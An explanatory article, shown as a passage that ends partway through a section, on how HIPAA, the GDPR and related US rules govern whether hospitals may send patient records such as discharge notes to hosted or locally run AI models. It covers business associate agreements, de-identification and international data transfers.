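# How Data Privacy Law Shapes Which AI Models Can Be Evaluated and Deployed

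## What privacy law regulates when a record is sent to a model

Data privacy law governs how organisations may collect, keep, use and share information about people. Two such laws matter most for AI in medicine. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers health information held by hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers personal information of every kind. Both laws predate products such as ChatGPT, but they now affect which AI models a hospital can use, and therefore which models get tested on real patient records.

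Suppose a hospital is sending home a 71-year-old woman after a week of treatment for heart failure. Her four-page discharge note includes her name, date of birth, diagnoses, drug doses and next appointment. The hospital wants an AI model to shorten it to half a page for her family doctor. It could send the note to a consumer chatbot, a commercial model it uses under contract, or a model on its own server. The legal position differs for each option, even though the three summaries might be much the same.

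Most of the evidence on how privacy rules affect model choice comes from health care. This is because hospitals hold a lot of text that the law strictly protects, they have strong reasons to summarise and search it, and medical researchers publish their tests of models on such text.

### What the law protects, and who has duties

Under HIPAA, the discharge note is protected health information (PHI). In short, *Definitions*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines PHI as information about a person's health, care or payment for care that comes from a body such as a hospital or insurer and that identifies the person or gives a reasonable basis for identifying them. PHI can be on paper or in computer files. The term excludes some similar records, such as a hospital's employment files on its own staff.

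HIPAA applies only to "covered entities" and their "business associates". eCFR's *Applicability* lists the covered entities as health plans, clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data between formats) and health care providers who send information electronically for standard transactions such as insurance claims. The hospital is a covered entity. A business associate is an outside company that handles PHI on a covered entity's behalf. The patient is neither, so HIPAA doesn't stop her from pasting her own note into any chatbot.

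The GDPR is broader. Its Article 4, *Definitions*, treats any information relating to an identified or identifiable person as personal data, and defines health data separately. The "controller" is the body that decides why and how to process the data, and a "processor" is a body that processes it on the controller's behalf. European governments are now negotiating changes to the GDPR, but the journalist Lexie White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data.

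The GDPR and HIPAA both regulate what people do with data. The GDPR covers processing, which includes nearly everything one can do with a record, such as storing, consulting, transmitting or erasing it. HIPAA also regulates disclosure, which means letting information out of the entity that holds it, including by giving an outsider access. Neither law lists approved or forbidden AI models, but these rules can still indirectly prevent a hospital from using a model if the only way to use it is to send the record to a company that lacks the right contract.

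### Three routes for one note

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model. Such models, including Meta's Llama models, are called open-weight. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their leading models. Customers instead send text to a company's servers through a chat window or an API, which lets one program send requests to another and receive answers.

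The quickest way to send a record to a model is through a chat window. When a junior doctor pastes the discharge note into a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI receives all four pages. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated in September 2026, the company collects prompts and uploaded files, and a saved conversation stays in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then removes it from its systems within 30 days, or later if it needs the data for security, fraud prevention or legal duties. Keeping data in this way is usually called "retention".

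Several groups may see the note. OpenAI monitors content for misuse, which can involve software, human reviewers or both. Vendors and affiliates may process the note, and authorities can obtain it where the law requires. OpenAI may also train its models on what individuals type unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Even if the doctor has opted out, clicking thumbs-up on the summary may allow the whole conversation to be used for training, according to OpenAI's help-centre page of the same title.

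Courts can also override deletion schedules. In 2025, during The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats and API content that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says this duty ended on 26 September 2025, although in October the company was still storing some data from April to September of that year. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts or answers.

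The only agreement on this route is between the doctor and OpenAI, so the hospital has no business associate agreement (BAA), the contract HIPAA requires before an outside company may handle PHI for a hospital. Under the GDPR, a company that uses chats to improve its own products is pursuing its own purposes, which suggests that OpenAI is a controller and not simply acting for the hospital.

On the contractual route, the hospital's software sends the same note through an API to a company that has signed a BAA. The text still leaves the hospital and reaches the provider. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, allows covered entities to use cloud services of any configuration if they have a BAA with the provider and meet the other HIPAA rules. Its guidance covers cloud services in general, which include hosted models.

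The BAA sets out what the provider may do with the note and requires the provider to protect it. The provider and any subcontractor that handles the note for it become business associates, directly liable under HIPAA for unauthorised uses and poor security. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *New HHS Guidance Makes Clear HIPAA Applies in the Cloud* that a cloud company that stores encrypted records is a business associate even if it has no key. In Europe the hospital would normally be the controller and the provider its processor.

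What the provider stores depends on the product and its settings. OpenAI does not train on business or API data by default, and in 2025 it normally cleared API text from its logs after 30 days. OpenAI's *HIPAA-Eligible Endpoints* (January 2026) required either ZDR or "Modified Abuse Monitoring" for PHI. A later page, OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*, refers to "Modified Retention" instead. On both pages, OpenAI allows PHI in the listed services even if it retains data, so a hospital with a BAA cannot assume that the provider stores nothing. Provider staff may read stored text within the limits of the contract, for instance to investigate suspected misuse.

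In the last route, known as local deployment, the hospital's engineers download an open-weight model and run it on a server in the hospital's own data centre. The note moves only between the hospital's machines, so the model's developer receives nothing and needs no BAA. The hospital decides what the server logs, how long the logs are kept and which employees can open them. It is still a covered entity, or in Europe a controller, with all its usual duties to protect the note, because summarising a record counts as processing. Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues (2026), in *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, count local control among the main advantages of "open-source" models, a looser term for much the same group.

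Software described as "local" can still send text to an outside company. Claude Code and Codex, coding assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI, both have versions that run on the user's own computer. Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* calls the Claude Code version "local mode", but the program connects to Anthropic, where the model is. Codex likewise sends text to OpenAI for processing. Running an open-weight model on a rented cloud machine also involves an outside company, so it requires a BAA.

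### Four sources of restriction

A statute, a contract, the model provider's terms or the hospital's own caution can each prevent a doctor from sending a discharge note to a model. A doctor who is told that "HIPAA doesn't allow" a certain model may therefore be facing a restriction other than HIPAA. Knowing which restriction applies matters because different people can lift each one.

The law rules out using a personal chatbot account because the hospital may not send the note to the chatbot's company without a BAA, however good the model is. HIPAA Journal reports that Oregon Health & Science University agreed to pay $2.7 million after investigators found that it had stored PHI on a Google cloud platform without first obtaining a BAA. That case concerned storage rather than AI, but a prompt that contains PHI raises the same problem. HIPAA does not restrict the model itself, so the hospital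 may use the same one under a BAA. It may also send a version of the note from which staff have removed enough detail to meet HIPAA's tests for de-identification. OpenAI offers a product for individual doctors, ChatGPT for Clinicians, that comes with its own BAA.

A contract can exclude a hosted model that the statute would permit. Suppose the hospital gives a research archive a de-identified copy of the note, and a university researcher signs a data use agreement to get it. If the agreement forbids sharing records with third parties, she cannot send the note to GPT or Claude through an API, even though the hospital's own doctors do so every day with the full version. She can still run Llama on her own machine. HIPAA may no longer apply to her copy, in which case only the agreement stops her from using a hosted model.

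Anthropic's BAA covers only the organisation that accepted it, so a partner clinic cannot rely on the hospital's. It covers the ordinary interface for sending messages but not the batch interface, which handles many requests together. That exclusion might affect a plan to summarise 50,000 old discharge notes. OpenAI's list of eligible services includes batches, so the two companies' models are not interchangeable for such a job.

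Providers' own terms also limit which models a hospital can use. OpenAI reviews requests for an API BAA case by case and approves most of them, but it offers no BAA for ChatGPT Business, a paid plan for companies. Anthropic by default keeps data sent to its most capable models for 30 days. It calls these Covered Models, and they include Claude Fable 5. A hospital that has chosen ZDR cannot use them unless Anthropic expressly authorises it. Without that authorisation, the hospital can send its discharge note to a less capable Claude model but not to Fable 5. HIPAA does not require this restriction, since Anthropic's BAA covers Fable 5 in some products for customers who accept the 30-day retention.

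The hospital's own caution also limits which models can receive a record. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *AI and Generative Technology Use at CUIMC* sorts about two dozen tools by the kind of data that staff may put into them. Personal chatbot accounts are for public information only. A doctor there could give the discharge note to Columbia's edition of ChatGPT but not to its edition of Claude, because only the former may receive PHI. The medical center warns that its approvals may differ from those of the wider university because of its own "risk management posture", even though both are under the same federal law.

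A cautious hospital may also permit less than its provider's BAA covers. OpenAI says its BAA covers ChatGPT's "Work" mode in eligible workspaces, but the medical center allows only public data in that mode in the desktop app. It does not explain why, though it warns that vendors often release features before its security staff have reviewed them.

Privacy requirements also apply to open-weight models that run locally. Staff at the medical center need a formal risk assessment before they install any local model that may process sensitive data. This requirement has a basis in law, because HHS expects every covered entity to analyse the risks to its electronic PHI. But the hospital chooses the form of the review and who carries it out, and a slow review can delay the installation of a downloadable model.

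It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether a hospital has barred a model out of caution or because it lacks a contract. The medical center's table marks Claude for Education as unapproved for PHI without giving a reason, which could be a committee's doubts or the lack of a BAA for that edition. The reason is clearer for Google's Gemini. Staff may not put PHI into the edition that comes with Google Workspace, but the Enterprise edition, listed as coming soon, is approved, and the medical center attributes the difference to HIPAA. A doctor who wants to use Gemini for the discharge note therefore has to wait for the Enterprise edition. One who wants Claude must first find out whether the obstacle is a missing contract, which someone could negotiate, or the hospital's own decision, which it could revisit.

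## Checking what HIPAA and other United States rules allow

The hospital in the discharge-note example now has to choose a model. Its engineer plans to run 500 old notes through one hosted model and one open-weight model, and two doctors will grade the summaries. Before running any notes, the engineer has to check, in order, whether HIPAA covers the holder of the notes, whether the text is PHI, whether the purpose is permitted, whether an outside company needs a BAA, and what security the law requires. The order matters because one answer can settle the rest. For instance, if the hospital first removes everything that identifies a patient, it doesn't need a BAA to send the notes to an outside company.

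### Is the holder covered?

A hospital can complete this check quickly because it is a covered entity. The answer is less obvious for companies that offer health chatbots directly to the public. HIPAA usually doesn't apply to them, even when the conversation is medical, because the law's duties depend on who holds the information. A chatbot company that deals only with the public is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. John D. Cook's *HIPAA compliant AI* (2026), a consultant's blog post, reports that OpenAI tells users of its consumer product ChatGPT Health that HIPAA and business associate agreements do not apply. The Federal Trade Commission and state consumer laws still limit what these chatbot companies may do with the data.

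If a hospital hires the same company to run a chatbot for its patients, the company becomes a business associate for that service. A patient could then ask two of the company's chatbots the same question and have HIPAA's protection only when using the hospital's.

It will soon be easier for patients to take their records outside HIPAA. HHS has amended the Privacy Rule, the part of HIPAA that governs how organisations use and disclose PHI. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that providers will have 15 days instead of 30 to give patients their records, and must transfer them to personal health apps for free. The changes take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A patient will be able to get her whole discharge note into a consumer app faster, but her hospital will still need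 a BAA to send the note to the app's company.

### Is the text still PHI?

The 500 notes are PHI as they stand. HHS explains in its guidance on de-identification that properly de-identified notes are no longer PHI, so the Privacy Rule does not limit who may receive them. HIPAA would therefore allow the hospital to send de-identified notes to any model. The hospital can de-identify the notes by removing a fixed list of identifiers, a method called Safe Harbor, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

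Safe Harbor lists 18 kinds of identifier: names; places smaller than a state; all parts of dates except the year; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses; Social Security numbers; medical record numbers; health plan numbers; account numbers; licence numbers; vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses; biometric identifiers such as fingerprints; full-face photographs; and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The list also applies to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The first three digits of a ZIP code can stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover, and so can ages up to 89.

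Here is an invented extract from the heart-failure patient's note. Creatinine is a blood measure of kidney function, which the heart drug lisinopril can impair.

> Ruth Keller, 71, record no. 4471902. Former mayor of Millbrook. Admitted 3 March 2026 with heart failure. Cough since visiting Fresno, California, in mid-February. Creatinine 1.1 on 4 March, 1.9 on 7 March. Stopped lisinopril 7 March. Creatinine 1.3 on 9 March. Home 10 March. Repeat blood test at Millbrook Clinic 17 March. Dr Osei to review.

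After Safe Harbor it might read:

> NAME, 71, record no. NUMBER. OCCUPATION. Admitted 2026 with heart failure. Cough since visiting California in 2026. Creatinine 1.1 in 2026, 1.9 in 2026. Stopped lisinopril 2026. Creatinine 1.3 in 2026. Home 2026. Repeat blood test at CLINIC 2026. Dr Osei to review.

The second version is much less useful for testing a summariser. In the original, Mrs Keller's kidney function worsened over three days and recovered within two days of stopping a drug, which her family doctor needs to know. In the stripped version, the readings could be months apart. The doctors marking the summaries can no longer check whether a model reported the length of stay or noticed that the next blood test was due a week after discharge. Replacing "Fresno" with "California" also makes a diagnostic clue much weaker, because Valley fever, a fungal infection that causes a cough, is common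 around Fresno.

The list does not mention intervals such as "three days later", so a careful editor could arguably keep some of the timeline, but would have to rewrite every note.

Dr Osei's name can stay, because HHS does not require hospitals to remove the names of staff. The words "former mayor" may have to go, because Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify the patient. HHS gives the example of a record that lists a patient as a former president of the state university, where almost any other detail would identify the person. A 71-year-old former mayor is a similar case.

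HHS makes no exception for free text, so a recognisable identifier has to come out wherever it appears, including in a paragraph about the patient's family. If the engineer uses a hosted model to remove identifiers, the model's provider will receive the full notes. This requires a BAA that authorises the provider to de-identify PHI.

#### An expert's determination

The expert route can preserve more of the data. An expert must find a very small risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results. HHS sets no numerical threshold for the risk. It requires no particular degree, but it looks at the expert's training and experience if it investigates.

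Experts typically ask how distinctive a combination of details is, and whether a public source links the same details to names. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together identify more than half of US residents uniquely, compared with about 0.04% for year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code. Blood pressure readings or the minutes between two doses may be unique to one patient, but few outsiders have a record linking them to a name. An expert might therefore let the engineer keep the intervals in Mrs Keller's note, for instance by shifting all her dates by the same number of days.

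The test depends partly on the anticipated recipient. HHS warns that a finding for one environment may not suit another, so an expert who approved the notes for use on a hospital server might need to reassess the notes before they go to an outside company. Some experts also put an end date on their findings because computing power and public data change.

#### The limited data set

HIPAA also defines a limited data set, which falls between fully identified and de-identified records. The hospital removes names, street addresses, record numbers and other direct identifiers but may keep full dates, towns and ZIP codes. Mrs Keller's timeline and her trip to Fresno would both remain. A limited data set is still PHI, and the hospital may disclose it only under a data use agreement and only for research, public health or health care operations. The recipient must promise not to identify or contact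 the patients and must hold its agents to the same restrictions. A researcher who receives a limited data set therefore cannot send it to a hosted model unless the provider accepts those terms.

| Form of the notes | What a tester keeps | Still PHI? | Agreement HIPAA requires before an outside company receives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full notes | Everything | Yes | BAA, if the company works for the hospital |
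| Limited data set | Full dates, towns, ZIP codes | Yes | Data use agreement |
| Safe Harbor | Years, states, most three-digit ZIP codes | No | None |
| Expert determination | Whatever the expert approves | No | None, unless the expert makes one a condition |

Some specialists doubt that Safe Harbor still protects patients. *Data Access and Governance* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, calls it inadequate for notes used to train language models, because a model can memorise a rare combination of diagnoses and drugs and later reproduce it. The guide's firmest example is a 2013 study in which Gymrek and colleagues identified people from de-identified genomes by inferring their surnames from public genealogy databases. The study is weaker evidence about discharge notes, though a long note can be very distinctive. The law is more lenient than the guide, since HHS does not treat a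 hospital as having actual knowledge merely because it has heard of such studies.

### Is the purpose permitted?

If the engineer keeps the notes as PHI, the hospital may use them without each patient's permission only for certain purposes, mainly treatment, payment and "health care operations", which roughly means running the organisation. Shortening Mrs Keller's note for her family doctor is treatment. Running 500 old notes through two models isn't part of those patients' care, so the engineer needs another ground for it.

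Health care operations include quality improvement, as long as generalisable knowledge is not the main aim of any resulting study. The Privacy Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. The Common Rule, the federal regulation that protects people in research, defines it similarly. So the same test, with the same models and notes, can count as either health care operations or research, depending on what the hospital wants to learn.

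A hospital that compares the models to decide which to buy, and gives the results to its purchasing committee, is doing quality improvement. It can go ahead once its own managers approve and it has a BAA for the hosted model. A hospital that wants to find out which kind of model best summarises heart-failure notes in general is doing research. It needs each patient's written authorisation, a waiver of that requirement, or notes in limited or de-identified form.

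The waiver can come from an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews the ethics of research on people, or from a separate privacy board. Either must find that the study poses no more than minimal risk to patients' privacy and could not practicably go ahead without the waiver or without the PHI. The Common Rule may also apply, usually because the study has federal funding. It exempts some studies of existing records from full ethics review, but that exemption does not replace HIPAA's authorisation or waiver.

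Projects often mix quality work with research. A hospital may start by choosing a product and then notice that its results would interest other hospitals. Under HHS's guidance on human research, an intention to publish does not by itself turn a quality project into research. Some institutions still send anything that might become a journal article to their IRB, while others let a department decide with a checklist. This is one reason hospitals under the same law end up testing different models.

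The classification also affects how quickly a tester can add a model. If a better hosted model comes out during testing, the first hospital can include it as soon as it has a suitable contract. The researchers may have to amend their protocol and wait for approval, because sending notes to another company changes the privacy risk that the board assessed. Published studies are therefore more likely to cover older models. Quality projects can test new models sooner, but hospitals often don't share the results.

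For both kinds of project, HIPAA generally limits the hospital to the minimum PHI it needs. If 500 notes are enough to compare two models, the engineer should not upload 50,000.

Some networks for sharing records permit fewer uses than HIPAA does. According to *Data Access and Governance*, TEFCA, a framework for exchanging records between health systems across the United States, does not include research among its permitted purposes, and "health care operations" does not cover all AI development. A hospital that wants to train or test a model on records from other hospitals therefore needs ordinary research agreements.

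### Does the outside company need a BAA?

Of the engineer's two models, only the hosted one requires a BAA, and only if the notes are full PHI. According to the law firm Hunton's summary of HHS's cloud guidance, the BAA must require the provider to follow the Security Rule. The provider must also notify the hospital of breaches of unsecured PHI.

Every company that handles the notes needs a BAA. Suppose the engineer reaches several models through a routing service, which forwards each request to the developer that runs the chosen model. The hospital needs a BAA with the routing service, and the routing service needs one with every developer that receives notes. A BAA with OpenAI would not cover requests the hospital sends through a routing service that has not signed one.

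An existing BAA may also predate the hospital's use of language models. *Data Access and Governance* reports that contracts written before 2022 often do not address model training, prompt retention or output logging. This omission does not allow a provider to train on the notes, since HHS limits a business associate to the uses that its BAA and the Privacy Rule permit. However, the parties could still disagree about what the provider may store. The guide recommends that hospitals insist on zero data retention and a ban on training. HIPAA does not specifically require zero retention, so a hospital that rejects a provider for keeping prompts for 30 days is applying its own policy.

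### What does the Security Rule demand?

HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals and their business associates to analyse the risks to electronic PHI and put safeguards in place. For the engineer's test, this means deciding who can open the notes and summaries, recording who does, protecting the notes in transit and dealing with the copies when the test ends. The rule applies equally to the server in the hospital's own data centre.

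When a hospital uses a hosted model, it shares the security work with the provider, and HHS expects them to state in writing who handles which measures. If the hospital manages user logins and leaves an old account open, the provider is not responsible for a failure that is solely the hospital's. Encryption alone is not enough for either organisation, because it does not stop malware from corrupting records or keep those records available in an emergency.

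The current HIPAA Security Rule labels many of its measures "required" or "addressable". Encryption is addressable, which means a hospital must use it if that is reasonable and appropriate, and otherwise must document why not and adopt an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. In January 2025 HHS proposed the largest revision of the rule in more than a decade. According to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*, the revision would remove this distinction and require organisations to keep an inventory of their technology. A local model server would presumably have to be listed.

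The revision is still a proposal. HHS had planned final action for May 2026 but now projects July 2027 and lists it as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) treats the new date as a sign that HHS has not given up on the proposal, while Clark Hill suggests that HHS may be narrowing it.

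The proposed rule would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (November 2026), the EHR Association, the trade group for makers of electronic health record software, objects that hospitals would have to guess what compliance means. It wants HHS to name existing government guidelines. For now, a hospital that tests a model has to meet the existing rule, though it would be sensible to encrypt the notes anyway.

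### The claim that HIPAA forbids outside models

None of these checks bars a hospital from sending PHI to an outside model, though medical AI papers often state otherwise. *Bridging the gap* (Workum, van de Sande and colleagues, 2025) states that the GDPR and HIPAA require that patient information not go to third parties, "including the developers or hosts of LLMs". *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) states that the two laws "often strictly prohibit" sending health records to external APIs.

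Both statements describe HIPAA incompletely because they leave out the BAA. The disclosure is lawful if there is a BAA, a permitted purpose and suitable security. Workum and colleagues in effect accept this in their next paragraph, where they advise hospitals that use outside hosts to sign strict contracts against data retention and retraining.

Jonker and colleagues used outside APIs themselves to answer patients' questions from excerpts of clinical notes. They ran smaller open models on their own computers and reached all the others through OpenRouter, a routing service, at a total cost of $109.45. This doesn't contradict HIPAA, because the notes came from a de-identified research archive, which has its own rules on outside services. But their results suggest what a hospital might lose by taking the claim literally. The proprietary models consistently scored highest at picking out the sentences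 that supported an answer. On some other tasks, MedGemma, an open-weight medical model from Google, came close with the right prompt.

Institutions can still have good reasons to refuse hosted models. Nahm, Yin and colleagues, in *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, acknowledge that BAAs can make hosted models compliant but think that many skin clinics should prefer local ones. A clinic that relies on a vendor is exposed to changes in the vendor's prices and data policies. Vendors also retire model versions within months, and the clinic must then validate its tools again. The risk to patients is greater when the data include photographs of conditions such as sexually transmitted infections. The paper cites a British teledermatology company that disclosed patients' photographs without proper authorisation in 2021.

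Smaller practices may also struggle to get a suitable contract. John D. Cook, who notes that he is not a lawyer, describes HIPAA-compliant hosted services as expensive, restrictive and bureaucratic, and says the cheapest plans offer no BAA. He concludes that small organisations may therefore gain more from local models than large ones do. Workum and colleagues, however, say local hosting is often too expensive for hospitals. Both may be right, depending on how large a model each organisation needs.

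These are reasons of cost, control and risk. A hospital that cites them for avoiding outside models can reconsider when prices fall or a vendor offers better terms, but it would have no reason to ask about either if it believed HIPAA forbids those models.

### Student records, genomes and Chinese models

A teaching hospital also holds data covered by other rules, which a BAA does not satisfy. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) protects students' education records, which can include evaluations of medical students, at schools and universities that receive federal education money. A school generally needs consent to disclose these records, but it may share them without consent with a contractor that does work its own staff would otherwise do, if the school keeps direct control over how the contractor uses and maintains them. A medical school could test a hosted model on student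 evaluations under a contract that gives it this control, but a lecturer who pasted them into a personal chatbot account would have no such contract.

Rules on genomic data can restrict what happens to a model after training. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives approved researchers conditional access to certain human genomic data. *Data Access and Governance* recounts that a 2025 NIH notice classed AI models trained on such data as "Data Derivatives", which carry the same access restrictions as the data. The concern is that the weights could reveal something about the people whose genomes were used in training. A team could fine-tune a downloaded open-weight model on these genomes but could not publish the new weights for anyone to use. Other researchers would have to obtain access before they could repeat the team's tests.

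Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted or prohibited transactions that give six countries, including China, or companies and people linked to them, access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. For health data, "bulk" means data on more than 10,000 Americans within 12 months, and for human genomes it means more than 100. The rule applies even if the data is de-identified or encrypted.

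Suppose the engineer wants to try a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that offers an API and also publishes weights. Sending DeepSeek's API 50,000 discharge notes from 12,000 American patients would exceed the threshold, even if the notes had been de-identified under Safe Harbor. Paying for the API would be a restricted transaction, so the hospital could proceed only if it met federal security requirements meant to keep DeepSeek from seeing usable data. Those requirements are hard to meet when the model has to read the notes. For genomes above the threshold, the rule prohibits the transaction outright. The 500-note test would be too small for the rule to apply, but if the notes were PHI, DeepSeek would still have to sign a BAA.

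If the hospital downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own server, no patient data goes to China and the rule does not restrict the test. The same is generally true if an American cloud company runs the weights and no Chinese company has access to the data, though the hospital needs a BAA with the cloud company. A Chinese model can therefore be lawful to run on the hospital's own server even if it is nearly unusable through its developer's API.

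## Checking what the GDPR allows

Suppose a public hospital in Porto wants to run the American hospital's test on 500 old discharge notes, with one hosted model from a US company and one open-weight model on the hospital's own server. Under HIPAA, the hosted model caused most of the legal work. The GDPR (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) also requires a legal ground for running the local model.

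| Check | Articles | Hosted model | Model on the hospital's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Extra condition for health data | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Processor contract | 28 | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | 35–36 | If the risk is high | If the risk is high |
| Transfer rules | 44–49 | If notes leave the EU or staff abroad can open them | No |

The engineer could avoid all five checks by making the notes anonymous, but this is harder than de-identifying them under HIPAA. The GDPR has no equivalent of Safe Harbor's list of 18 identifiers. Notes are anonymous only if nobody could identify the patient by means "reasonably likely to be used". A note about a former mayor with an unusual illness might fail that test even if it contains none of the 18 identifiers.

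The GDPR doesn't cover the data of people who have died, whereas HIPAA protects their records for 50 years after death. Some of the 500 heart-failure patients will have died since they went home, but the engineer can't treat their notes as free to use, because national law and medical secrecy may still protect them. A family history can also contain health data about living relatives.

### Two grounds for one test

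Article 6 lists six legal bases for processing personal data, and the hospital needs at least one. A public hospital would probably rely on a task in the public interest, which must have a basis in EU or national law. Public authorities can't use "legitimate interest" as a basis for their official tasks, but a private clinic could use it if the patients' interests don't override it. Consent is also possible, but the hospital would have to find 500 former patients, any of whom could withdraw consent later.

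Because the notes contain health data, the hospital also needs one of the ten exceptions in Article 9, which otherwise prohibits processing such data. One exception covers providing care and managing health services, if the people handling the data have a duty of professional secrecy. It clearly covers shortening a note for a family doctor and plausibly covers comparing two models to decide which to buy. Another exception covers scientific research, but it requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for patients, such as replacing names with codes.

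The line between quality work and research matters less under the GDPR than under HIPAA. The GDPR's preamble gives research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded studies, and Article 5 presumes that research is compatible with the hospital's original purpose for collecting the data. However, Article 9 lets each member state add its own conditions for health data. France, for instance, requires outside companies that host health records to hold a special certificate, so a hospital in Lyon may be unable to use a provider that is acceptable in Porto.

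The engineer should also check what the hospital has told its patients. Under Article 13, a hospital that collects data from patients must tell them who will receive it and whether it will leave the EU. Before using the data for a new purpose, the hospital must tell them what that purpose is. A privacy notice from 2019 is unlikely to mention an AI company.

### The processor contract

The hospital needs an Article 28 contract with the hosted model's provider, roughly the European counterpart of a BAA. The provider must process the notes only on the hospital's documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, secure the data, help the hospital answer patients' requests and allow audits. If it hires another company to process the notes, it needs the hospital's authorisation and must impose the same duties on that company. As under HIPAA, a routing service would therefore need a contract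 with each developer.

A provider that trained its next model on the notes would become a controller for that use. It would need its own legal basis and Article 9 exception, and the hospital would need a legal ground for sharing the notes.

The contract must also require the provider to delete or return the notes when the service ends, unless EU or member state law requires it to keep them. That exception doesn't cover US law, so a US court order like the one that made OpenAI preserve chats in 2025 could leave a provider unable to comply with both the order and its contract with the hospital.

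### The impact assessment

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, particularly with new technology. Large-scale processing of health data always requires one. The GDPR doesn't define "large-scale" by a number of records. A test on 500 notes might not count, but summarising every discharge in a large hospital probably would. Each country's regulator also publishes its own list of activities that need an assessment.

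The hospital has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to patients and set out its safeguards. It must also seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one. For the hosted model, the risks would include the provider retaining patient data and someone accessing it from abroad. For the local one, they might include an unsecured log of prompts or too many staff with access to the server. Either model could also put a wrong drug dose in a summary.

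If the assessment finds a high risk that the hospital can't reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the regulator first. The regulator has eight weeks to respond, can add six more and can pause the deadline while it waits for information. A newer model may well come out in the meantime. The hospital can save time by writing one assessment for a set of similar uses, such as several models under the same contract, and reviewing it when the risk changes.

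### Sending notes outside the EU

The transfer rules apply when the hospital sends notes to a company outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). They also apply when a company outside the area can open notes stored on a European server.

The engineer should first look for an adequacy decision under Article 45, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Data can then go there without a special transfer contract. The decision for the United States, made in July 2023, covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework by publicly committing to its rules. More than 3,700 had joined by November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The engineer can look the provider up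 on the US Department of Commerce's public list.

If the provider isn't on the list, the usual alternative is standard contractual clauses under Article 46. The Commission wrote these terms, and the foreign company that signs them promises European levels of protection. The clauses don't bind the company's government, so since *Schrems II*, a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the hospital and the provider must also assess whether the other country's authorities could obtain the data in ways that EU law doesn't accept. If so, they must add safeguards or stop the transfer.

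A language model needs the note in readable form, so the hospital can't protect it the way it would protect a backup, by encrypting it and holding the only key. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, considered cloud services that need readable data in its 2021 guidance on extra safeguards. It could not find a technical measure that would protect the data if the foreign government's powers were excessive. Whether the clauses are enough for a hosted model therefore depends mainly on the other country's surveillance law.

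Article 49 allows a few exceptions, such as a patient's explicit consent after a warning about the risks. These exceptions are a poor basis for a tool that sends hundreds of notes abroad every week.

#### Why a European server may not be enough

Some providers offer to store or process data in Europe. This reduces routine transfers, but under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can still require a company under US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened.

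Under European law, such an order isn't enough to justify handing over the notes. Article 28 allows a processor to depart from the hospital's instructions only when EU or member state law requires it, and under Article 48 a foreign order isn't enforceable in the EU unless it is based on an international agreement. A provider that receives an order might have to break either American law or its contract with the hospital.

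An American investigator is unlikely to want 500 discharge notes from Porto, so the impact assessment might reasonably rate this risk as low, but it still has to address the risk. The engineer should ask where the provider stores the notes, where the model runs, which staff can open the notes from abroad and which country's courts can give the provider orders. Selecting a European region changes only the first two answers.

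### Can the EU-US framework survive?

The Court of Justice annulled two earlier adequacy decisions for the United States, Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. Both cases began with complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer who later founded the privacy group noyb. The court objected to American surveillance law and to the lack of legal remedies for Europeans.

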